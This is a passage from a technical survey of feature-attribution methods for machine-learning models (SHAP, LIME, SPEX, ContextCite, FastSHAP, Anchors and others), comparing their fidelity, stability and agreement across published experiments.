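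Kernel thinning chooses background rows by looking for a small subset that matches the whole data set more closely than a random sample does. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) reports that this makes explanations more accurate and less variable. Hwang and colleagues found that kernel thinning can reduce differences in the size of the scores, but that the rankings remained about as unstable as with random rows. Summarising the data by the centres of k-means clusters made the runs agree more closely, but the resulting explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full training data, because the cluster centres define a different v.

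### True to the model or true to the data

The case for marginal removal is that an explanation should give no credit to a feature the model does not use. Someone who wants to change Model A's output learns from the scores 2 and 0 that only the first scale matters. With scores of 1.01 and 0.99, they might waste effort on the second. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) treats the choice as a causal problem. Causal reasoning supports marginal removal because changing x2 while holding x1 fixed does not change the output. The study also compared marginal and conditional scores on data with up to 561 features.

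The case for conditional removal is that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs should not affect the explanation of a real one, as it does for Model B. Olsen and colleagues also cite an argument that only conditional removal is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Conditional removal can also reveal indirect effects. If a lender's model ignores sex but uses features that correlate with it, sex can get a nonzero conditional score. This helps someone looking for indirect discrimination, but misleads anyone checking which inputs the model uses.

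Marginal scores are better for debugging a model or finding out which inputs would change its output, as long as the altered inputs are plausible. Conditional scores are better for finding out which measurements carry information about the output, if there are enough data to estimate the scores. Both requirements can easily fail when there are hundreds of correlated features.

Adding up the scores of correlated features sometimes avoids the choice between marginal and conditional removal. If a group of features is independent of the others and does not interact with them, its total is the same under both. Aas and colleagues recommend presenting such totals, but real groups rarely meet these conditions. They sorted the 28 features of a mortgage-default model into 12 groups by correlation. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under their conditional method and lowered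 it most under marginal removal.

Even conditional scores do not measure effects in the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42 per cent drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. In the paper's simulations, the scores often differed from the true effects even in sign, and the mismatch grew with the number of features. It occurred even when the features were independent, the relationship was linear and the model was accurate. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value depends on the feature's distance from its average, so a feature that always raises the outcome gets a negative score for anyone whose value is below average. Dividing each score by that distance brings the results closer to the true effects, but Ragodos and colleagues still advise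 using the scores only to suggest hypotheses that researchers must then test by other means.

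## Experiments with hundreds or thousands of features

Researchers can check estimates against exact scores for tree ensembles and simulated data, but not for a neural network with 1,000 input features. At this scale, the features are mostly words or sentences in a language model's prompt, or regions of an image. Methods for such inputs assume that the output has a simple structure, and researchers test these methods against the model's outputs instead.

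### Tests that do not need exact scores

One way to test a surrogate is to draw new random masks after fitting it, run the model on them and compare the outputs with the surrogate's predictions. Researchers usually report fidelity as R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the model's outputs. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, one that always predicts the average output has an R² of 0, and one with larger errors than that has a negative R².

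The other common test removes the features with the highest scores and measures how much the output changes. A bigger change counts as evidence of a better attribution. A variant keeps only the top features and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

Neither test measures how close the scores are to the Shapley values. Exact Shapley values can fail the first test. For the product x2·x3·x4 on its own, with an input of all ones and a baseline of zeros, each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. An additive surrogate with these scores predicts 2/3 when two features are present, although the true output is 0. Its R² over the eight masks is −0.90. The best additive surrogate uses the Banzhaf values, 1/4 each, and has an R² of 0.43. A low R² for SHAP is therefore weak evidence that the software estimated the Shapley values badly.

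### The Fourier expansion

The usual assumption is that the output depends on a small number of interactions, each among a few features. The Fourier expansion that OddSHAP uses makes this precise, with a coefficient F(T) for each group of features T:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T}F(T)\,\chi_T(S),\qquad \chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$

For the running example, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3·x4, the expansion is

$$v=\tfrac98-\chi_1-\tfrac18(\chi_2+\chi_3+\chi_4)+\tfrac18(\chi_{23}+\chi_{24}+\chi_{34})-\tfrac18\chi_{234}$$

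Nine of the 16 coefficients are nonzero. If the model had another 996 features that didn't affect its output, still only nine of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients would be nonzero. A method that could find those nine groups could recover v completely.

The terms are uncorrelated over uniformly random masks, so each accounts for variance equal to its squared coefficient. In the example, the single-feature terms account for 67/71 of the variance, which is the same 94 per cent that the equal-weight surrogate reached earlier.

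An effect that requires k features at once produces 2ᵏ coefficients of size 2⁻ᵏ. A three-way product produces eight coefficients and a 20-way product produces about a million, so the assumption only suits low-order effects.

### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the large coefficients without listing all the groups. The method borrows from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal:

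1. SPEX draws eight random sets of features and combines them in all 256 possible ways. A combination keeps the features that belong to an odd number of the chosen sets. These combinations are the masks.
2. It runs the model on the 256 masks and takes a Fourier transform of the outputs, which gives 256 sums. Every coefficient of v falls into exactly one sum. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
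3. To find out which group a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX flips the same features in all 256 masks and repeats step 2. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped features.
4. Small coefficients in the same sum act as noise and can make some of the signs wrong. A decoder corrects these errors and identifies the group.
5. SPEX does all this with three independent collections of masks. When it finds a coefficient in one collection, it subtracts it from the sums in all three. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so the search continues until it finds no more.

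If the coefficient of {2, 3, 4} in the example is alone in its sum, the sum is −1/8. Flipping feature 2 then changes the sum to +1/8, while flipping feature 1 has no effect. Flipping one feature at a time would reveal the whole group but take d repetitions. SPEX instead flips sets of features chosen by a BCH code, a type of code used in digital communications. About 5·log₂ d repetitions are then enough to identify a group of up to five features. The basic decoder always succeeds if the number of wrong signs plus the size of the group is at most five.

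For 1,000 features, this takes 43,008 model evaluations, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features d. The rest of the computation is of order s·k·d, apart from logarithmic factors, for s interactions of order at most k. By comparison, an exhaustive list of groups of five among 1,000 features would have about 8 × 10¹² entries.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT on film reviews, and with a three-billion-parameter Llama model on two question-answering data sets, DROP and HotpotQA. The features were words in the reviews and in DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA. The table gives the average R² on 10,000 unseen masks per input, after each method used about 16,000 to 43,000 evaluations, depending on d.

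| Data set | Features (d) | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 64–127 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

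The fair comparison for SPEX is with LIME and Banzhaf, since the test does not suit Shapley values. SPEX beats both throughout, but on DROP it leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained. It has no clear advantage when d is small enough to list the interactions. For HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, a regression with every interaction up to order three reached 0.72, while SPEX reached 0.67.

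For the longest reviews, SPEX found 82 nonzero coefficients on average. Even if each belonged to a group of five different words, more than half of the words in such a review would not appear in any group.

Kang and colleagues also explained a wrong answer to a modified trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track and the correct answer is not to pull the lever. The prompt adds that pulling the lever may cause strain, "as you haven't yet stretched". The Llama model answered correctly only 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX found a strong three-way interaction among the words "you haven't yet", and many words in that sentence had negative effects. Although the sentence gives a further reason not to pull the lever, removing it raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent. This is good evidence that the explanation had identified a real influence on the model's answers,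 although the model was still usually wrong.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of evaluations per explanation are too many to run on a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by using a second regularity, that large interactions usually come with large coefficients for their subsets. They tested this by leaving out one feature at a time from each group with a large coefficient. On samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80 per cent of the time. The product x2·x3·x4 fits this pattern perfectly, since every subset of {2, 3, 4} has a coefficient of the same size.

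Boosted trees are good at learning such functions because a tree can split on one feature and then on the others below it. ProxySPEX runs the model on uniformly random masks, trains boosted trees to predict the outputs, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. A leaf has only a constant term. At a split, each term's new coefficient is half the sum of its coefficients in the two branches, and the coefficient of the same term with the split feature added is half their difference. For example, a tree that outputs 0 when feature 1 is absent and 2 when it is present has a constant of 1 and a coefficient of −1 for feature 1, as in the expansion above. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fidelity of the full set. OddSHAP selects its interactions in the same way.

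Butler and colleagues set the number of evaluations to between 2 and 8 times d·log₂ d, which gives the ranges in this table.

| Data set | Features | d | Inputs tested | Evaluations (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | words | 256–512 | 20 | 4,100–36,900 |
| DROP | words | 256–512 | 50 | 4,100–36,900 |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 64–128 | 50 | 770–7,200 |
| MS-COCO | image patches and caption words | 60–85 | 50 | 710–4,400 |

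ProxySPEX had an R² about 15 to 25 per cent higher than an additive surrogate fitted with the lasso. The comparison left out SHAP because its R² was negative in the earlier tests. On the film reviews and MS-COCO, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth of the evaluations. The total time fell by less, to about a third and a fifth of SPEX's respectively, because fitting the trees also takes time. In the removal test, the features ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20 per cent more than the lasso's did.

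The trees do badly when none of an interaction's smaller subsets has a large coefficient. Suppose the output is 1 if an odd number of features 2, 3 and 4 are present and 0 otherwise. The only nonzero coefficient besides the constant belongs to {2, 3, 4}. Splitting on any one feature leaves the average output unchanged on both sides, so the tree-fitting algorithm has no basis for choosing one of these three features first. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on an artificial function with ten groups of five features, where the groups' smaller subsets had no nonzero coefficients. SPEX does not rely on those subsets, so it is the better choice for functions like this if the user can run enough evaluations.

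ProxySPEX has also been applied to a problem with 50,000 features, each a training image for an image classifier. An evaluation required retraining the classifier on a random half of the images, and earlier research had supplied 300,000 such results. ProxySPEX found near-duplicate images and pairs of images that reinforced each other. These findings are examples to inspect, so they show that the computation is possible at this size but do not measure its accuracy.

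### Which passages led to an answer

When a language model answers a question about a long document, a user may want to know which passages the answer came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats each sentence of the document as a feature. The value v(S) is the log-odds that the model would generate a given statement from its answer if it received only the sentences in S. ContextCite evaluates v on random subsets of the sentences, fits an additive surrogate with the lasso and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score.

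Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that removing a sentence rarely changes the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more, so the lasso can work with fewer evaluations than features. In one example, they used 32 evaluations for a document of 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

*ContextCite* tested its method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, with two small language models. With 32 evaluations, the method matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients and text similarity in the removal test. It also did at least as well overall as removing one sentence at a time, which takes one evaluation per sentence. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for one-at-a-time removal, partly by running a smaller language model in place of the original, but the scores become less faithful as the substitute gets smaller.

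ContextCite also gave the highest score to a planted malicious instruction more than 95 per cent of the time. This task is easier than most because a successful attack makes one passage control the answer.

A high score means that a sentence influenced the answer, not necessarily that it supports the answer. A sentence that the model misread should also score high. Additive scores also cannot show how sentences work together. Suppose v is 1 only if two particular sentences are both present. Under uniform masks, each sentence then scores 1/2. Each also scores 1/2 if either sentence is enough by itself. The pair's Fourier coefficient is +1/4 when both sentences are needed and −1/4 when either is enough. This difference can matter more than the scores to someone checking whether an answer depends on a single source.

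### Explainers that need one pass

Another way to save evaluations is to train a network that takes an input and outputs all d scores at once. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains this network on KernelSHAP's regression problem, so no Shapley values have to be computed first. Each training step draws an input and a coalition S, and the network outputs scores for that input. On tabular data, a correction then spreads any gap equally over the features so that the scores add up to the right total. The loss is the squared difference between v(S) and the value that the additive surrogate with those scores gives for S.

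With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimizing this loss gives the exact Shapley values for inputs from the training distribution, but the loss does not constrain the scores for other inputs.

On three tabular data sets with 12 to 96 features, one pass of FastSHAP was as accurate as permutation sampling with reversed orders using 200 to 500 evaluations. With 96 features, even 500 evaluations cover fewer than three pairs of orders, so this accuracy is modest, though FastSHAP is very fast. For photographs divided into 196 regions, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in under three seconds after about two and a half hours of training, while standard KernelSHAP took 18 hours.

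The image tests also show that the choice of removal test can change which method does better. When Jethani and colleagues removed the top-ranked regions of these photographs, accuracy fell further with FastSHAP's ranking than with that of KernelSHAP using the same value function. Over the whole range of removals, accuracy averaged 0.51 for FastSHAP and 0.61 for KernelSHAP. When they kept only the top-ranked regions, KernelSHAP did better, with 0.82 compared with FastSHAP's 0.79. Neither result shows which method was closer to the exact Shapley values.

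Later explainers learn from estimated scores instead. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains an explainer on noisy estimates from a few model evaluations. This can work because a network trained with squared error learns the average of its targets, so random errors in the estimates tend to cancel.

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) trained a text explainer on Shapley values estimated from 25 random feature orders per input. On new restaurant reviews, its feature rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the 25-order rankings, about the same as rankings from three random orders. On a data set of sentence pairs, the explainer's correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.74 for KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples, although the explainer had a lower squared error.

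Yang and colleagues also tested the explainer on unfamiliar text. After training on restaurant reviews, it had a correlation of about 0.50 on sentences from film reviews. KernelSHAP with 100 samples reached 0.46, so the explainer was still competitive with an estimate that takes little compute. But this was a fairly easy test, because both data sets are about sentiment and share much of their vocabulary. Yang and colleagues advise against explaining predictions on unfamiliar data without checking the results.

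Averages also hide bad explanations of individual inputs. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, give the example of a restaurant review that a model classed as negative. The one-pass explainer missed the phrase "not amazing", which an estimate using much more computation identified as important. To detect such cases, they either train 20 explainers with different seeds and measure how much their explanations differ, or train another network to predict the explainer's error.

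On census data, the mean squared error was 0.014 overall but less than 0.003 for the half of inputs that looked most reliable. The other half must therefore have had an average error of at least 0.025, over eight times as large. For inputs that look unreliable, the method also runs a sampling estimator and takes a weighted average of its scores and the explainer's. This reduced the error even when the sampling estimate was worse than the explainer's. The detectors are trained on the same data as the explainer, so they may also fail on inputs unlike that data. For example, twenty networks can give similar scores that are all wrong.

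### What the tests can miss

SPEX can fail when many interactions matter about equally, because too many large coefficients then fall into the same sums. This failure usually shows up as a low R² on unseen masks, but the test cannot detect effects that those masks rarely trigger.

Suppose a model with 1,000 features computes 2·x1 plus the product of 20 other features, and the input is all ones. Uniform masks, as used in image LIME, almost never keep all 20, so the surrogate 2·x1 has an R² of about 0.999999. It gives each of the 20 features a score of zero, although removing any one of them would lower the model's output from 3 to 2. The model breaks the sparsity assumption because the product has about a million equally small coefficients, but the test does not detect this.

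This happens because uniform masks nearly always remove about half of the features. With 1,000 features, more than 99.8 per cent of masks keep between 450 and 550, but the Shapley formula gives those sizes only about a tenth of its weight. High fidelity on such masks therefore shows that the surrogate can predict the model's output on about half a prompt, but not that Shapley values calculated from the surrogate are accurate or that it is right about small changes to the full prompt.

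The removal test uses inputs closer to the original but checks very little of the explanation. In the running example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 would pass perfectly, even though features 3 and 4 matter exactly as much as feature 2. Removing the top feature lowers the output by 2 and removing the top two lowers it by 3, the largest falls possible. Correct scores can also fail the test when features are redundant. If two passages contain the same fact, removing the higher-ranked one may change nothing.

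The result of a removal test is also hard to judge without knowing the best possible result. In the 1,000-feature example, the surrogate would rank feature 1 first and choose the second feature arbitrarily. Removing both would usually lower the output from 3 to 1, which looks like a success, but removing the best pair would lower it to 0. For a real model, nobody knows the best possible result, so published comparisons show only which method did better.

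A user can partly close this gap by also testing the surrogate on masks that remove only a few features. In the 1,000-feature example, a mask that removes ten features at random will remove at least one of the 20 about 18 per cent of the time. With a hundred such masks, the user would see about 18 falls in the output that the surrogate failed to predict.

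## Tests of fidelity, repeatability and agreement between methods

### Models with known reasoning

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a large neural network, but researchers can build models from formulas in which each part's contribution is known. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 random formulas with 2 to 1,024 features. Each formula is a sum of terms, such as e^x4 or log(x1·x4), with at most three features per term. Up to 95 per cent of the features have no effect on the output. The correct explanation of a prediction is the value of each term.

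The methods score every feature separately, but a term with several features has a single value, so Carmichael and Scheirer added up the scores of features that share a term and compared the total with the term's value. In the running example, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3·x4, this test would check feature 1 by itself and features 2, 3 and 4 as a group, whose correct total is 1. The Shapley values of 1/3 each would pass, but so would scores of 1, 0 and 0. LIME's equal-weight scores of 1/4 each would fail, because they add up to 3/4.

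Errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the interaction order. KernelSHAP was the most accurate of the five methods tested. LIME produced no explanation for many of the more complex models, which is the only reason its average error seemed to fall as features were added. It produced explanations for 39 per cent of the models, compared with 91 per cent for KernelSHAP. It typically failed by altering inputs to values for which the formula was undefined, such as a negative number inside a logarithm.

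Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models and additive neural networks on four real data sets. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of contributions have the same proportions. On the three tabular data sets, the average distance was at most 0.003 for KernelSHAP and between 0.06 and 0.95 for LIME. On handwritten digits reduced to 120 pixels, it was 0.049 for KernelSHAP and 0.253 for LIME. If the two sets of contributions have the same norm, even a distance of 0.049 means a total error of about 31 per cent of that norm. In the worst digit explanation from each method, some contributions had the wrong sign.

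This test suits SHAP better than LIME. In an additive model, a group's total Shapley value under marginal removal is exactly the group's contribution minus its average contribution. LIME's coefficients are slopes, which Carmichael and Scheirer multiplied by the feature's value to get a contribution. For the term x1² at x1 = 1, a perfect local line has a slope of 2, so the product is 2, although the term contributes only 1. Part of LIME's measured error therefore comes from a difference in definition. This difference doesn't affect KernelSHAP, so the growth of its errors with more features and interactions is better evidence of a real problem. The cause could be too few coalitions or the background data, which the test reduced to 100 cluster centres.

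### Rerunning LIME with new seeds

When a model's reasoning is unknown, a simple check is to run the same method twice and compare the two lists of top features. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. It ranges from 0, when the lists share no features, to 1, when they are identical.

Tan and colleagues show two LIME explanations of the same photograph with a Jaccard index below 0.4, even though each run used 16,384 altered images. If each explanation lists 20 superpixels, the two lists share at most 11. This is a poor result, because two random lists of 20 from an image with 40 superpixels would share 10 on average, for an index of about 0.33.

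They then explained 100 ImageNet photographs with ten seeds each and compared the top 20 superpixels. With a kernel width of 0.25, LIME's average index was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while the two GLIME versions gave stable lists with 200 to 400 samples. At this width, removing LIME's weights made it much more stable, which fits the earlier explanation that Euclidean distance makes the weights vanish. At widths of 1 and 5, removing the weights or the ridge penalty made little difference.

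Stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy. A program that always listed features in alphabetical order would have a Jaccard index of 1. At a width of 0.25, GLIME-Binomial has a milder version of this problem because it hardly alters the images.

Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5, with ten participants in each of two tests. For correct predictions, participants rated how well the explanation matched their own intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against 2.96 for LIME. For wrong predictions, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against 2.33. A high rating does not establish that an explanation is faithful, because a faithful explanation of a model that relies on the background of a photograph should look wrong to a person.

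### Stable explanations from a poor surrogate

In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) measured both stability and fidelity. They replaced LIME's linear surrogate with a neural decision tree. Their method fits an ordinary decision tree to the altered inputs, replaces each hard split with a smooth transition, and then adjusts all the splits together to match the model's outputs more closely.

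The explanations are for a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular data sets with 4 to 80 features. Stability is the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs, and fidelity is R² on altered inputs. The table gives stability first and R² second for four of the data sets.

| Data set | Features (d) | Linear surrogate | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
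| California Housing | 8 | 0.999, 0.30 | 0.999, 0.89 | 0.973, 0.96 |
| Covertype | 54 | 0.984, 0.36 | 0.983, 0.56 | 0.931, 0.63 |
| Digits | 64 | 0.980, 0.24 | 0.961, 0.44 | 0.816, 0.58 |
| Ames Housing | 80 | 0.998, 0.87 | 0.996, 0.51 | 0.990, 0.71 |

On California Housing, linear LIME gave almost the same explanation every time, but its surrogate accounted for only 30 per cent of the variance in the model's output. A user who reran it would have gained unjustified confidence from the consistent results. A variant called DLIME fits its surrogate to a fixed cluster of training rows instead of random samples. It had a perfect stability score of 1.000 on every data set, but its R² on California Housing was 0.26.

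The neural decision tree had a higher R² than the linear surrogate on every data set except Ames Housing, which had the most features and where the linear surrogate was clearly better. A flexible surrogate has more to learn from the same sample, so it may lose its advantage as features are added, but one data set is not enough to establish this.

### Fidelity depends on the neighbourhood

Low fidelity can come from a surrogate that is too simple or from altered inputs that are too far from the original input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called HF-LIME. It draws samples from a ball around the input, with more near the centre. It then fits a surrogate made of hinge functions, such as max(0, x1 − 5), which is zero up to 5 and then rises linearly. Adding hinges gives a line that can bend, and multiplying them captures interactions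 between features.

Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and LEMON on five data sets with 9 to 32 features and three kinds of model. LEMON samples from the same ball as HF-LIME but fits a linear surrogate. On average, the root-mean-square error on 50,000 samples was 47 per cent lower for LEMON than for LIME, and a further 32 per cent lower for HF-LIME, so both the sampling and the surrogate helped.

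The next table gives the errors for a neural network trained on the Wine data, which has 13 features. The network outputs probabilities, and LIME's default width for 13 features is 2.7.

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

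The same method can look excellent or poor depending on the width. At a width of 4, LIME's surrogate had an error above 0.5, which is worse than always predicting a probability of 0.5, since that guess is never off by more than 0.5.

A low error can also be meaningless. For a naive Bayes model of breast cancer, LEMON's error was 0.263 at a width of 1 but only 0.001 at the default width of about 4.2, probably because the model's output is almost constant that far from the data. A surrogate that predicts a constant would then fit nearly perfectly without explaining the original prediction. R² avoids this problem because it compares the error with the variance of the output.

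A better fit does not guarantee better scores either. HF-LIME's formula scores a feature by adding up the coefficients of all the hinges that involve it, even those that are flat at the input. If the surrogate were 3·max(0, x1 − 5) and the input had x1 = 2, feature 1 would score 3, although a small change in x1 would not change the surrogate's output.

### Sampling the decision boundary

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, chose a different place to sample. If an input is far from the decision boundary, every altered input nearby may get the same class, which gives a surrogate little information about what would change the decision. ABLE works as follows:

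1. It adds a little noise to the input to create 150 neighbours.
2. For each neighbour, an adversarial attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model predict another class.
3. A second attack starts from the result and searches for the smallest change that restores the original class. The two points now lie close to the boundary, on opposite sides.
4. ABLE fits a logistic regression to all these pairs and uses its coefficients as the explanation.

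Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 neural networks trained on six data sets with 6 to 54 features. The best version of ABLE, which needs the model's gradients, had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. A version of ABLE that only runs the model reached 0.831.

For one network on the 54-feature data, R² was 0.972 for ABLE and 0.026 for LIME. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because each method was scored on its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test points lay within 0.2 of the input, after scaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1. With 54 features, this moves a typical feature by about 0.03 standard deviations, and most smooth models are nearly linear over such a small distance. LIME had to fit the model over a much wider region, so the two scores measure success at different tasks. Testing both methods on the same points, at several distances, would be fairer.

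Khadka and colleagues measured stability by adding slight noise to the input instead of changing the seed. The average Jaccard index of the top five features was 0.93 for the most stable version of ABLE, 0.90 for GLIME and 0.88 for LIME. One data set has only six features, so any two lists of five share at least four and the index cannot fall below 0.67. Results varied widely on the 54-feature data set, which is a more demanding test. LIME's index there was 0.31 on one network and 0.88 on another.

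None of these tests of new surrogates used more than 80 features. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list the data behind ten earlier LIME variants, and much of it has even fewer features. The only tabular data set for one variant was Iris, which has four. The results are useful for choosing a method for a small table, but of little use for one with a thousand columns.

### When methods disagree

Practitioners rarely have a fidelity test available, so many compare explanations from several methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such tools. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method on a prediction, and 21 said they often ran into disagreements between explanations. One described two explanations of a loan denial that differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted for or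 against it.

Nearly all interviewees thought that scores from different methods could not be compared directly as numbers. They looked at which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these concerns. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both.

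"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, text and images. Each sampling method ran either until more samples made no significant difference or with far more samples than earlier work recommended. Sampling noise therefore cannot explain most of the disagreement between methods.

Agreement was lower with 20 features than with seven, and lower still on news text, where words are the features. For the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Some of this decline is expected by chance, because two random lists of five out of seven features share 71 per cent of their entries on average, while two random lists of 11 out of 44 words share 25 per cent. Images were an exception, with LIME and KernelSHAP reaching a feature agreement of 0.95 on superpixels, although two gradient-based methods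 had a rank correlation of only 0.001 on individual pixels.

Much of the disagreement comes from methods measuring different things. For the model 2·x1 + x2 with x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 3, the gradient is 2 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, so feature 1 ranks first. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0.2 and 3, which puts feature 2 first. Both rankings are correct, since a one-unit change in x1 has more effect but x2 contributes more to this output. The experiments fit this explanation. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs agreed poorly.

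Krishna and colleagues then showed about 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Participants chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. A better approach is to decide first whether the question is about small changes, removed features or something else, and then choose a method that measures it.

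*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. This may give users more consistent explanations, but it changes the model, and two methods can agree and both be wrong. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on data with 12 features. It treats it as established that explanation methods disagree and that fidelity and stability are distinct.

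### Uncertainty ranges and certified rankings

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP report how uncertain their scores are by fitting the surrogate with Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each score. More samples narrow the range around the value that the surrogate would reach with unlimited samples, which can differ from the effect of removing the feature. In the running example, the range for feature 2 under equal weights would narrow around 1/4, although removing that feature lowers the output by 1.

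Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the top-ranked features really belong at the top. A feature that comes first in a noisy ranking may be there partly by luck, so their test takes into account that it was selected for having the highest score. When all scores have the same standard error s and independent, normally distributed errors, the test simplifies to comparing the top two estimates:

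$$p=2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\phi_{(1)}-\hat\phi_{(2)}}{s\sqrt2}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 95 per cent confidence, the gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors.

This threshold does not depend on the number of features. A simpler approach would test every pair of features and apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so the gap would have to be about 7.5 standard errors, which would take roughly seven times as many samples.

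To certify several ranks, the procedure tests first place, then second place and so on, and stops at the first failure. If the top two estimates are too close, it cannot certify first place. In the running example, the procedure would quickly certify feature 1 as the most important. It should usually stop there, because features 2, 3 and 4 have equal exact scores. A variant certifies which features are in the top K, but not their order.

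A user cannot simply keep sampling until the test succeeds, because repeated testing raises the probability of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker's SPRT-SHAP uses a test designed for repeated checking, while their StableSHAP calculates how many more samples it needs to separate features whose attributions are too close to rank. Both can take a very long time when attributions are nearly tied.

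The test also assumes that errors in different scores are independent. Drawing separate coalitions for each feature ensures this, but permutation sampling does not. In the running example, features 2 and 3 have equal exact scores, but their errors are negatively correlated. If both scores come from the same 1,000 orders, a test with the 2.8 threshold would report a difference about 11 per cent of the time instead of 5. KernelSHAP's errors can be correlated too, but Goldwasser and Hooker found that the test remained valid in their experiments and was slightly conservative.

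Certification covers only sampling error. Changing the background data set or retraining the model can change the exact scores and therefore the ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the most important feature changed in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. In one credit example with 20 models that differed only in their training seeds, SHAP ranked income first for about half and the debt-to-income ratio first for the rest. Each ranking could be correct for its own model, because strongly correlated features let equally good models rely on different ones. The paper proves that with such features, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and free of ties. It proposes combining explanations from many retrained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. This suits someone studying the data, but a rejected applicant needs an explanation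 of the model that made the decision.

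## Rules with guaranteed precision

Certifying a ranking protects users from sampling error, but they still have to guess how the model would treat other inputs. A rule covers those inputs explicitly. Anchors estimates a rule's precision by sampling, while logic-based methods prove that a rule has no exceptions.

### How Anchors finds a rule

Anchors starts with an empty rule, which every input satisfies, and adds one condition at a time. To test a rule, it keeps the rule's features at their actual values, draws the others at random, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues copy the other features from a random row. For text, they swap in similar words of the same part of speech, and for images, they lay another picture over the remaining superpixels.

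By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 altered inputs are enough to estimate a single rule's precision to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the number of features d. A very precise rule needs even fewer. If the prediction stays the same for 59 altered inputs in a row, the user can conclude with the same confidence that the rule's precision is at least 0.95.

The main difficulty is the number of possible rules. With at most three conditions per rule, there are 166,750 rules for 100 features and about 167 million for 1,000. Testing each of the 167 million on 740 inputs would take over 120 billion model runs.

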